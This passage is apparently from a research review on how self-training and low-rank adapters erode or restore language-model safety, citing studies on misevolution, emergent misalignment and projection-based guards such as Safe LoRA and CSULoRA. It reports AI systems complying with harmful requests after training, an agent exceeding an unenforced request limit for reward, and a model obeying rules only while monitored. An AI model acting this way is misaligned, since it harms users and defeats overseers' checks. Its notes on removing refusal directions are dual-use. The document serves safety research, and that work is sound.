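Africa and Mani deliberately gave their models flaws before self-training. Shao and colleagues instead tested three published systems whose developers had only tried to make them better at coding, planning or using a computer. All three became less safe. One had trained with a rank-16 adapter, so low rank did not prevent the loss of safety, though it may have reduced it.

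Shao and colleagues call such unintended changes "misevolution" and also found them in agents that improve without training. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code at first, but only 54.4% once it could consult strategies it had saved from earlier tasks. Its weights never changed, so no limit on weight updates could have prevented the drop.

### How the three systems learned

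In Absolute Zero, one model writes coding tasks and solves them. Zhao and colleagues started it with a single program that returns its input. The model practised predicting a program's output, finding an input that produces a given output, and writing a program from examples. As solver, it earned 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a badly formatted one. Declining a task would count as a wrong answer, so the scheme never rewards a refusal.

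Zhao and colleagues took one safety precaution, rejecting programs that used certain sensitive Python packages, but this protects only the computer that runs the code. They also noticed that a version based on Llama-3.1-8B occasionally produced worrying reasoning, which they called an "uh-oh moment".

*SEAgent* (Sun, Liu et al., 2025) trained an agent that reads screenshots and controls a mouse and keyboard. One language model writes increasingly difficult tasks for unfamiliar software, and another labels each of the agent's actions as correct or as leading to failure. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then rewards actions that resemble the correct ones, for example by how close a click lands to the right spot, and an additional term pushes the agent away from those that led to failure. The agent's success rate across five applications rose from 11.3% to 34.5%. The best version also went through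 supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause of its changes.

*AgentGen* (2024) describes a looser form of self-training. GPT-4 wrote 592 simulated environments and the planning tasks within them, and a conventional planning program solved the tasks. A model then learned to imitate 7,246 of these solutions.

| System | Source of the tasks | Source of the training signal | Update method |
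|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | The model itself | Running code | Very likely full fine-tuning |
| SEAgent | A separate model | A separate judge model | Uncertain |
| AgentGen (70B version) | GPT-4 | A planning program's solutions | LoRA, rank 16 |

The entry for Absolute Zero is inferred from its learning rate of 0.000001, which is typical of full fine-tuning and very low for LoRA. None of the three systems took its main training signal from the model's own agreement or confidence, so their results provide little evidence about collapse under majority-vote rewards.

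### Safety scores before and after

Shao and colleagues compared the published weights of each system with those of its starting model. For Absolute Zero, they tested four models on three sets of harmful requests: HarmBench (400 requests), HEx-PHI (300) and SALAD-Bench (about 21,300). They also gave the two coding models 160 malware requests from RedCode-Gen. Other language models judged the answers. The first three columns of scores show the percentage of answers rated safe, and the last shows the percentage of requests refused.

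| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

Every score fell. Some of the individual changes could be due to chance, since a drop of 4.5 points on HarmBench is only 18 requests. But chance can't explain the drops of 5.7 to 9.4 points on SALAD-Bench, because that benchmark is more than 50 times as large as HarmBench.

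Refusals fell most sharply on RedCode-Gen, where the smaller coding model refused 50 of the 160 malware requests before self-training and one afterwards. However, the judge counted an answer as a refusal only if the model clearly declined and wrote no code, so irrelevant or broken code did not count. The model may have learned to respond to everything with code after being rewarded for thousands of coding answers. Shao and colleagues do not report how much of the code it wrote for the malware requests would have worked as malware.

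All four models were also base models, which have had little or no safety training. Under the HarmBench judge's rules, which Cho and colleagues reprint, vague or very short answers do not count as harmful, so a model can be rated safe because it answered poorly, even if it did not refuse. Absolute Zero made its models more capable, raising the smaller coding model's score on a set of MATH problems from 54.0% to 72.6%. Some of the drop in safety may therefore come from harmful answers that became good enough to count. These results show that self-training made the models' output more dangerous, but they are weaker evidence that it erased safety training.

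SEAgent and AgentGen started from models that had already learned to follow instructions or act as agents. Shao and colleagues gave SEAgent 140 risky computer tasks of ten kinds. It completed the unsafe action in 39.5% of them before self-training and 55.3% afterwards. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on tasks with phishing websites, but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks with CAPTCHAs. The figures for each kind are rough because each kind had only about 14 tasks.

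A more skilful agent will complete more tasks, including unsafe ones. To separate skill from willingness, Shao and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge whether the agent intended the unsafe action. By this measure, the agent became less safe on most kinds of task. The trained agent carried out harmful instructions that the original had explicitly refused. For example, when told to insert a horrific picture into a normal video to startle viewers on social media, the trained agent opened an image editor's menu and began the task.

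### What the rank-16 system shows

Of the three, only AgentGen is known to have used low-rank training. It started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a chat model with safety training. Shao and colleagues tested it on 2,000 cases in which an agent could cause harm by using tools, and found that the share of safe outcomes fell after training.

The adapter improved performance only slightly. Average progress rose from 79.0% to 81.5% on the planning tasks most like its training data, and from 43.8% to 48.8% on less similar tasks. A low-rank adapter can therefore reduce safety even when it adds little skill.

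How the developers selected the model could have contributed. They saved a checkpoint after each of the last six passes through the data and chose the one that planned best. If an earlier checkpoint had been nearly as skilful and much safer, they would still have rejected it under this rule.

There is no fully fine-tuned version of the same 70B model to compare with, so the size of any protective effect is unknown. Comparing AgentGen with Absolute Zero wouldn't help, because they differ in model size, starting behaviour, training data, learning method and safety test. A fair comparison would train one safety-tuned model on the same self-generated tasks twice, once with low-rank updates and once with full fine-tuning.

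### A gradual decline over 200 steps

Scores from before and after training don't show when safety was lost, so Shao and colleagues ran Absolute Zero themselves on the two 7B models for 200 steps and measured safety on HarmBench every ten steps. The smoothed safety scores declined gradually. By contrast, a customer-service agent that learned through memory stayed stable for 50 rounds and then suddenly became unsafe after a customer gave it a high rating for an unjustified refund.

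A gradual decline in safety gives a developer time to notice and stop training, but it creates a conflict between safety and performance. Zhao and colleagues found that their 7B and 14B coding models kept improving at the practised tasks beyond 200 steps, so a developer who looked only at coding scores would have continued training. Two hundred steps are also too few to show whether the safety loss would level off.

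To look for the cause, Shao and colleagues inspected the tasks and solutions that the 7B coding model had produced, and found ordinary coding material with nothing explicitly harmful in it. They then fine-tuned the original model on all the correct solutions, using supervised learning. Its safe rate on HarmBench fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, more than twice the drop seen after reinforcement learning, which had lowered it to 63.5%.

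Shao and colleagues suggest that the main cause may be optimisation pressure rather than bad data. Their experiment is better evidence against bad data than for optimisation pressure, because switching to supervised fine-tuning changes several things at once. The result fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning tends to keep a model closer to the original.

Shao and colleagues restored some of the self-trained 7B general model's lost safety by training it on 1,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers. Its safe rate on HarmBench rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the 64.0% it had before self-training. The repair also needs outside data and human supervision, which self-training is supposed to avoid.

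### The case that verifiable rewards preserve safety

Cho and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Harmful answers became slightly less common on average across their six trained models, but two models trained with supervised fine-tuning gave harmful answers 24.8 percentage points more often. The paper does not report whether all the weights were trained or LoRA was used, so its results can't show whether a rank limit helps.

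The disagreement with Shao and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because the average improved only due to the two models based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Over all five safety tests combined, the other four models gave harmful answers about 2.4 percentage points more often after training. Even the improvement in the two mathematics models depends on which judge scores the answers. In the largest test, their share of harmful answers fell from 62.6% to 52.6% in one model and 38.0% in the other, but their scores from a second judge, which rated harm from 0 to 4, fell only from 2.90 to 2.86 and 2.76.

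Cho and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect safety to survive. They suppose that a model can respond to a prompt in several ways, or paths. Before training, each path r has a probability p(r), a chance g(r) of earning the reward and a chance s(r) of being safe. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal trained model multiplies each path's probability by

w(r) = e^(g(r)/β)

and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Paths that earn more reward become more common, and a smaller β makes the shift stronger. The model's average safety on that prompt changes by

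Cov(s, w)/E[w].

Here E[w] is the average of w under the original model, and Cov(s, w) = E[sw] − E[s]E[w] is the covariance between safety and reward weight. The covariance is negative when unsafe paths earn more reward, and zero when safety and reward are unrelated. The proof by Cho and colleagues shows that the formula gives the change exactly, although they present it as an upper limit on the size of the change.

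Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time and otherwise complies. If neither response can earn a reward, w is the same for both, so the covariance is zero and the refusal rate stays at 90%. If complying always earns the reward, refusing never does, and β is 0.5, then w is 1 for refusing and about 7.4 for complying. E[w] is then about 1.64 and the covariance is about −0.58. Dividing the covariance by E[w] gives a change in safety of about −0.35, so the refusal rate falls to about 55%.

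Cho and colleagues also derive a worst-case limit that does not require zero covariance. In this example, the limit on the change in safety is 117 percentage points, which rules nothing out because the change cannot exceed 100.

The covariance has to be extremely close to zero when the KL penalty is weak. Cho and colleagues set β to 0.0001 for their 7B models. At that strength, a path whose chance of success is 0.001 higher gets e^10 (about 22,000) times the weight. Real training stops well before this ideal solution, so the formula does not predict such extreme changes in practice. But it gives little reason to expect safe behaviour to persist if safe and unsafe paths differ even slightly in how often they succeed.

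A more basic problem is that the formula treats every prompt separately. Mathematics training never rewards compliance with a harmful request, so the formula predicts no change on such requests. Absolute Zero's models also trained without harmful requests, yet they became less safe. This is probably because the same weights produce answers to training problems and to harmful requests, so an update for one can alter the other. A limit on updates would have to prevent this spillover, which the formula leaves out.

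### When breaking a rule earns more reward

The covariance is clearly negative when a model can get more reward by breaking a rule within the task itself. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built simulated workflows with this property and trained Qwen3.5-4B on them with GRPO. In one workflow, the model has computing jobs to finish, either locally or through an external service. The instructions limit the number of external requests, but the software does not enforce the limit. The reward measures how much useful work the model completes. Every task is possible within the limit, but exceeding it lets the model do more work.

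Shen compared training on this task reward alone with training that subtracted 1 from the reward whenever the model broke a rule. A program checked the full record of actions, so a model could not erase a violation by correcting it later. Each figure below comes from 48 attempts, two at each of 24 tasks.

| Measure | Before training | Task reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe completion under the restricted limit (%) | 72.9 | 25.0 | 91.7 |
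| Useful work under the restricted limit (0 to 1) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Useful work under a higher limit (0 to 1) | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Safe completion means reaching the task's minimum goal without breaking any rules. All three models reached the goal in every attempt, so the fall in safe completion from 72.9% to 25.0% comes entirely from rule violations. The reward was accurate, and the model trained on it became more productive. A developer who checked only the quality of the work would have missed the violations.

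The penalty works by making the rule more rewarding to follow than to break. If following the rule can earn a reward of at most 0.70 and breaking it can earn 0.95, any penalty above 0.25 is enough. When Shen raised the limit on requests to the external service, the model trained with the penalty made permitted use of the extra requests in 93.8% of attempts, so it had not simply learned to avoid the service.

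Rule-breaking spread even when most training tasks did not reward it. Shen trained one model entirely on tasks that rewarded violations and another on a mixture in which only 25% of tasks did. At the same early stage of training, the first model broke the rules profitably in 81.3% of attempts and the second in 18.8%. After 128 updates, the second model did so in 97.9% of attempts, so adding harmless tasks had slowed the change but not limited how far it went.

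As with Absolute Zero, prevention worked better than repair. When Shen added the penalty only after a model had learned to break the rules, the model still broke them in 34 of 48 attempts, compared with 44 when training continued without the penalty. The model trained with the penalty from the start broke them in four of 48, though on a different selection of tasks.

The penalty also helped on new kinds of work. In 32 unfamiliar tasks, the rules for approving and publishing a result changed partway through. Safe completion was 67.2% before training, 53.1% after training on task reward alone and 89.1% after training with the penalty. On harder tasks that combined these changes with limits on outside services, the penalty raised safe completion only from 45.3% to 56.3%.

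Shen does not state whether the training used LoRA or full fine-tuning, and did not vary the rank. The experiment supports changing the reward, which is a different guard from limiting the weights. Changing the reward requires a program that can recognise every violation, which is feasible for a count of external requests but much harder for open-ended harmful requests. Shen's models trained on tasks supplied from outside, but a model that writes its own tasks could produce some whose rules the program does not cover.

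### Training while in use

Some models update their weights while in use, training on the questions or text they receive. A March 2026 study found that test-time reinforcement learning, which usually relies on a majority-vote reward, amplifies whichever behaviour already dominates. A May 2026 study examined test-time training on text that worked against refusals. After one step, low-rank runs had lost less safe behaviour in all five models compared, but by step five the difference had disappeared in four of them. This suggests that low rank slowed the loss but did not limit its eventual size.

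## Large changes of behaviour from very small adapters

A rank-one adapter can change far more of a model's behaviour than its size suggests. Researchers have used such adapters to make well-behaved models give harmful answers on subjects the training data did not cover, and to teach models to refuse harmful requests. People chose the training examples in nearly all these experiments, so the results are better evidence of what a small update can do than of what self-training will do.

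### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training data to unrelated questions. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding answers with security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about topics other than code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that the original model misbehaved in 20% of its answers to eight selected questions and 6% of its answers to a larger set of 48. The misbehaviour largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

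An emergently misaligned model gives dangerous advice to someone who asked an innocent question. This differs from a loss of refusals, where a model complies with harmful requests, such as a request for malware. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures refusals separately. In the usual test for emergent misalignment, a judge model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish.

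Turner, Soligo and colleagues found in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a single rank-one adapter is enough to produce emergent misalignment. They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Signals inside one of their main models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, have 5,120 components. A rank-one adapter on a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix trains 10,240 values, less than a millionth of the number of weights in the model.

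A very small adapter may be enough because the model already represents the difference between a reckless speaker and a careful one. Nadaf gave the untouched 14B model the same text twice, after an instruction that described the speaker as either dangerously reckless or cautious. From the differences in the model's internal signals, Nadaf derived four directions for each of four subjects, and these overlapped heavily between subjects. When the signals were pushed along the shared directions, up to 45.4% of the model's answers were misaligned, while a random push of the same size had no such effect. Nadaf changed signals rather than weights, but a rank-one update can have a similar effect because it moves a matrix's output along a single line.

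### When a lower rank spreads misalignment further

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code at four ranks and collected 800 answers from each model. Misalignment fell as the rank rose:

| LoRA rank | 1 | 8 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers (%) | 10.4 | 7.4 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| Coherent answers (%) | 79 | 86 | 92 | 93 |

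The higher-rank models answered more often in code, which could have hidden some misalignment. But among answers in ordinary prose, the misaligned share also fell, from 15.8% at rank 1 to 3.1% at rank 64. Over four random seeds, 0.34% of the fully fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with 3.41% at rank 32.

This is the opposite of what a rank guard should do. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little room to learn flawed coding as a separate skill, so training instead strengthens a general tendency to misbehave, which also produces flawed code. That tendency may be easy to strengthen. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Soligo and colleagues have argued that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task.

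Some measurements of the weights support this explanation. At rank 32, the update from insecure code lay along the misaligned direction 3.7 times as strongly as expected by chance, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning. But the pattern did not appear when Drake and Eberstadt repeated the measurement with a misaligned direction built independently of the insecure-code models.

The trend with rank comes from one seed per rank. Every rank-64 adapter also fitted its training data better than every rank-1 adapter, so Drake and Eberstadt attribute the trend to how far each adapter had trained rather than to rank alone. The trend did not appear in the 7B and 14B versions of the model, where misalignment stayed at about 2% or less at every rank.

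Training the 32B model on bad medical advice caused similar rates of misalignment under both methods, with 25.1% of answers misaligned after LoRA and 22.1% after full fine-tuning. Good medical advice produced 1% or less under either method. These results show that a lower rank isn't automatically safer, but they don't establish that it generally makes misalignment worse.

### One direction with a large multiplier

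The usual rank-one recipe sets the scaling constant α to 256, while a common rank-32 recipe sets it to 64. With standard LoRA, the multiplier α/r is then 256 at rank 1 and 2 at rank 32. If the learned matrix BA had a Frobenius norm of 0.01 in both adapters, the rank-one adapter would change its weight matrix by 2.56 and the rank-32 adapter by 0.02. (Drake and Eberstadt used a variant that divides α by √r, which would make the rank-32 multiplier about 11.)

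The large α scales up the change along the only direction the adapter can use. A rank-32 adapter can combine 32 smaller changes in each matrix, but a rank-one adapter has to produce the same effect with one. The rank-one result therefore shows that misalignment needs few directions, but the change in the weights may still have to be large.

The learning rate can also determine whether a rank-1 adapter learns anything. When Drake and Eberstadt cut it to about a third, their model with a rank-1 adapter wrote no code and was no more misaligned than a control trained on secure code. A developer could prevent misalignment this way, but the model would not learn the task either.

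### How robust the effect is

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested whether emergent misalignment lasts and how easily it reverses. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. They also ran the phases in the order safe, risky, safe. One version used a single rank-one adapter with α = 256, and the other used rank-32 adapters throughout the model with α = 64.

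Both versions became misaligned on the risky advice. Both also seemed at first to recover after only about 40 examples of safe advice, and the rank-one model then stayed aligned through a second phase of risky advice. But this apparently lasting recovery was mostly an effect of answer length, because the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and models that had recovered could become misaligned again.

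Turner and colleagues had reported that the adapter's direction turned sharply at about the time misalignment appeared. Rao and colleagues also failed to reproduce this internal warning sign. They saw one sharp turn, near step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with the change in behaviour, and in later phases the direction swung irregularly. A developer could not rely on this signal to stop training in time.

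These findings weaken claims about how suddenly misalignment arises and how easily it reverses, but Rao and colleagues do not conclude that the effect is absent. Their experiment can't isolate the effect of rank, because the two versions also differed in α, learning rate and the number of adapters. They found no strong sign of misalignment on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, so the results provide little evidence about refusal rates.

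Low rates of misalignment need particular caution. Nadaf fine-tuned the 14B model on both versions of Betley and colleagues' code, and 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after the insecure version, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational one. The educational version was the control that defined the original effect, so that control failed at this size. The result for bad medical advice at 32B is much stronger, because under LoRA the bad advice made misalignment about 100 times as common as the matching good advice did.

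### Adding refusals with small updates

Small updates can also make a model safer. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained chat models on 4,000 harmful prompts paired with safe responses, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning. They then tested the models on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals), general knowledge and mathematics.

| Model | Training | Successful jailbreaks (%) | Knowledge (%) | Mathematics (%) |
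|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.1 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | 7.8 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full | 0.1 | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 18.3 | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA | 0.5 | 53.5 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full | 0.1 | 9.3 | 32.6 |

LoRA removed most of the successful jailbreaks with little damage to the model. Full fine-tuning removed nearly all of them but did much more damage. Llama's knowledge score of 9.3% is lower than guessing would produce on four-option questions, which suggests that the model was declining to answer rather than forgetting facts. Mou and colleagues also found that such models often refused harmless instructions. Some of LoRA's advantage may therefore come from changing the model less, especially in Qwen, where it also left more jailbreaks working.

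Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, made a fairer comparison by testing a checkpoint after every pass through the data. They trained three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion weights on harmful requests paired with refusals. At similar levels of safety, the LoRA models kept more of their ability in mathematics, science and coding than the fully fine-tuned ones. In the 14B model, rank 1 gave the best or nearly the best balance between safety and ability. Adapters on 16 middle layers out of 48 did about as well as adapters on every layer in mathematics and science, and slightly worse in coding.

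The advantage disappeared in a small chat model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, when the ability to preserve was following instructions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain the difference with a simplified linear model that has already learned one task and then learns another. If the new task needs q directions and the adapter has rank r, the share of the old task that the model loses is at most about

(r − q)/D,

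where D measures how many directions the old task is spread over. The formula applies when r is at least q. Training uses the spare directions to erase parts of the old task, because those parts only add noise to the new one. With r = 8 and q = 1, the loss is at most 7% if D is 100, but can reach 70% if D is 10.

On this account, reasoning survives refusal training because reasoning is spread over many directions and refusal needs few. The same model implies that if refusal is the old behaviour and depends on only one direction, a single spare direction in the adapter is enough to erase it. An adapter with exactly the rank the new task needs would leave refusals intact, but developers rarely know that rank. This reversed case is inferred from the mathematics, which also assumes that the two tasks use perpendicular directions, and real refusals may not be so separate from the new task.

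### Whether small updates can remove what they add

If a small update can add refusals, a small update should be able to remove them. For edits to a single known direction, the algebra supports this. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) describes a method that increases refusals by adding a rank-one matrix to each weight matrix that writes to the model's main internal signal. Each added matrix pushes outputs along a "safety direction" ŝ, a vector of length one. To prevent a weight matrix W from writing along that direction at all, an editor can replace it with

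(I − ŝŝᵀ)W = W − ŝ(ŝᵀW).

The subtracted matrix, ŝ(ŝᵀW), also has rank one. A rank cap therefore permits both edits, although ordinary training won't necessarily produce a harmful update just because one exists.

Training a small adapter can make a model more harmful when the training data favours harmful answers. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) trained rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 200 pairs of answers with the labels reversed, so that training favoured the more harmful answer. The resulting models complied with 26.6% of harmful requests on average, compared with 11.2% for adapters trained on the better answers. Reversing the labels for helpfulness gave 15.3%, so most of the increase came from the harmful preferences rather than the training method.

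Compliance rose with the number of training steps and levelled off between 1,000 and 2,000. The adapter may have limited further gains, or the model may have learned all it could from 200 pairs. Paul used only one rank for these adapters, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

Removing unwanted behaviour can be harder than adding it. Nadaf tried three ways of editing the weights after misalignment training, and none removed the tendency to misbehave. Further training worked better in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026), where good examples from almost any subject or kind of task reduced emergent misalignment to nearly zero. But a self-training loop has no obvious source of such examples, and Rao and colleagues' experience with answer lengths is a reason to check that any recovery is genuine.

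### How far the evidence applies to self-training

None of the adapter experiments above used a self-generated reward, and most used data that people had selected for being harmful or for containing refusals, which arithmetic practice does not include. Harmless data may still cause some misalignment. In *Position* (2026), training on unusual aesthetic preferences made 5.9% of coherent answers misaligned, and training on a taste for scatological content made 4.5% misaligned. These rates are low enough to need the same caution as Nadaf's.

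A model trained on its own text can still become misaligned if the training signal carries misalignment. Askin and colleagues had a student model write its own answers to harmless prompts while a misaligned teacher model scored each token. The student became more strongly misaligned than when it learned to imitate the teacher's answers. Self-training has no separate teacher, so a flaw would have to come from the model itself or from its reward. Self-training does not always make existing flaws worse. Emergent misalignment fell when Africa and Mani's large models trained on their own answers.

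Reinforcement learning can also strengthen an existing tendency without rewarding it directly. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) found that rank-8 training made a specially prepared model more likely to follow rules only while monitored.

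## Keeping updates away from the directions that carry safety

If one direction is enough to change how a model treats harmful requests, choosing which directions an update can use may work better than limiting how many it can use. Researchers have tried two opposite approaches. Some find the directions that matter for safety and remove the part of each update that lies along them. Others find the directions in which alignment training moved the weights and keep updates within those, on the theory that movement there is safe. Alignment training turns a base model into a chat model that refuses harmful requests. Both approaches assume that safety has its own distinct directions, which a developer can find.

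### Safe LoRA

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, took the approach of keeping updates inside the alignment directions. Their method needs a base model and its aligned version, such as Meta's Llama base and chat models. For each weight matrix, they compute the difference

V = W_aligned − W_base.

After ordinary LoRA training, the method projects each layer's adapter update onto the output directions of V and measures the cosine similarity between the projected and original updates. Layers with low similarity get the projected update, and the others keep the original. The correction needs no safety examples or further training.

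Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples raised the share of harmful requests it answered without a refusal phrase from 3.0% to 45.5%. Using Safe LoRA to project the updates in about 11% of the layers lowered this share to 8.8%, while the summaries' quality score fell only slightly, from 50.7% to 49.8%. Another test used Alpaca, a set of about 50,000 ordinary instructions, with no harmful examples added. The model answered 86.7% of harmful requests after training with plain LoRA, compared with 6.7% with Safe LoRA.

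The projection itself may do less than its name suggests. The exact formula, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, equals the identity matrix whenever V is square and has full rank, in which case it leaves the update unchanged. To save time, Hsu and colleagues normally used VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the Frobenius norm. This multiplies the part of the update along each output direction of V by σ²/‖V‖, where σ is that direction's singular value. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, these factors average ‖V‖/4096. If ‖V‖ were 4, the average factor would be about 0.001, and the formula would delete most updates almost entirely. Some of Safe LoRA's success may therefore come from returning a few layers to their original state. (The exact formula also restored safety in their tests, so V may have fallen short of full rank, or rounding errors may have mattered.)

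### How CSULoRA corrects an adapter

*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) replaces Safe LoRA's all-or-nothing choice for each layer with a graded one. It takes the singular value decomposition of the same difference V and keeps only the strongest components, enough to account for 95% of the sum of squared singular values. The left singular vectors of these components form a matrix U_L, and the right singular vectors form a matrix U_R. The projections P_L = U_LU_Lᵀ and P_R = U_RU_Rᵀ pick out the output and input directions that alignment training changed most.

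These projections split the adapter's update ΔW into four blocks. The energy E of a block is its squared Frobenius norm. CSULoRA leaves the block inside both sets of directions alone and multiplies each of the others by

1/(1 + E/E_ref),

where E_ref is the energy of the untouched block plus 5% of the total energy. Suppose the four blocks have energies of 1, 1, 1 and 7. E_ref is then 1.5, which gives these factors:

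| Where the block lies | Formula | Energy | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside both the output and input directions | P_L ΔW P_R | 1 | 1 |
| Inside the output directions only | P_L ΔW (I − P_R) | 1 | 0.60 |
| Inside the input directions only | (I − P_L) ΔW P_R | 1 | 0.60 |
| Outside both | (I − P_L) ΔW (I − P_R) | 7 | 0.18 |

The factors come from minimising the change to the original update plus a penalty on energy outside the alignment directions. Setting the derivative to zero for a block with penalty λ gives the original block divided by 1 + λ, and CSULoRA sets λ to E/E_ref. The corrected update can have up to twice the adapter's rank, so CSULoRA then replaces it with the closest matrix of the original rank.

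This rule leaves at least 1/21 of every block, because E_ref is at least 5% of the total energy and λ is therefore at most 20. The rule does not cap the size of the update. If the original update were ten times larger, the factors would stay the same and the corrected update would also be ten times larger.

### What CSULoRA achieved

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters on 1,000 unsafe examples and 19,000 examples of following detailed instructions. They measured instruction-following with the IFEval benchmark and refusals with AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

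| Model | Training | Instruction-following (%) | Harmful requests not refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 73.6 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | LoRA | 83.0 | 60.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe LoRA | 80.9 | 62.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | CSULoRA | 79.2 | 1.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | None | 76.5 | 2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | LoRA | 84.4 | 48.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Safe LoRA | 85.1 | 4.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | CSULoRA | 85.8 | 1.4 |

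CSULoRA restored refusals in both models. Llama kept 60% of its improvement in instruction-following, and Gemma kept all of its own. Safe LoRA worked on Gemma but failed on Llama, where its default threshold may have been a poor fit.

The authors acknowledge that they tested few models and that their refusal detector matches phrases, so it can't tell whether an answer is harmful. They also describe the alignment directions as a proxy that may be noisy, incomplete or mixed up with learning unrelated to safety. The difference between a base model and a chat model includes everything the chat model learned, such as how to hold a conversation. They therefore present CSULoRA as a practical correction without a formal guarantee.

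The test also differs from self-training. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues added unsafe examples because harmless data had damaged safety only inconsistently in their trials, whereas a model practising arithmetic trains on none. They corrected each adapter once, after training. They didn't test shrinking each adapter by the same amount in random directions, so we can't tell from the results how much the choice of directions contributed.

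### Whether safety has directions of its own

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, ran that kind of control with full fine-tuning on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. Like CSULoRA, they took the strongest directions of the difference between the aligned and base models. They compared these with random directions that captured the same share of an update's energy.

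Each aligned model was first trained on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and only part of the resulting update was kept. Updates confined to the alignment directions did more harm than updates confined to random directions, the opposite of what would be expected if the alignment directions were safe. In Llama-2-7B, training on harmful answers raised the harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.41 on a scale from 1 to 5. Keeping only the part of the update in the strongest half of the alignment directions gave a score of 2.61, while keeping a random half gave 2.09 or 2.15, depending on how the half was chosen. The alignment directions were also slightly better for mathematics, with 26% accuracy against 25% for random ones. The other models showed the same general pattern, so these directions seem to strongly affect whatever the model is learning, good or bad.

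The control matters because a guard can look effective simply by shrinking the update. Keeping a random half of the directions removed about 79% of the harm that training had added to Llama-2-7B.

Ponkshe and colleagues next tested the other approach, deleting the part of an update that lies along the alignment directions. They trained models on a mix of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then removed the strongest alignment directions from the update. Harmfulness fell about as fast as when they removed random directions, but mathematical ability fell faster.

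To check whether a safety subspace exists elsewhere, the researchers measured how much the main directions of different updates overlapped. Alignment and harmful training have opposite effects on safety, so if safety had its own directions, those two updates should share them. Yet the harmful update overlapped most with the mathematics update. This may be partly because both started from the same aligned model. But when the researchers made models safe by training only on safe answers, the mathematics update overlapped more with that safety update than the harmful update did, which a shared starting point doesn't explain.

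They found no separation in the models' internal signals either. The signals produced by two collections of harmful prompts sometimes overlapped less with each other than with those produced by mathematics problems. The weight results also held for individual layers and with a different method of safety training.

These experiments cover only linear subspaces, and the projections acted only on a matrix's outputs, whereas CSULoRA considers inputs as well. The results are compatible with the evidence that changing one direction can switch refusals on or off. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that such directions exist in a particular model at a particular time, but dispute that they belong only to safety and stay fixed as the model learns, which is what a guard on weight updates needs. Developers have continued to build such guards. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*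 (2026) lists five that restrict the direction of updates during training, though it also states that safety overlaps heavily with general learning.

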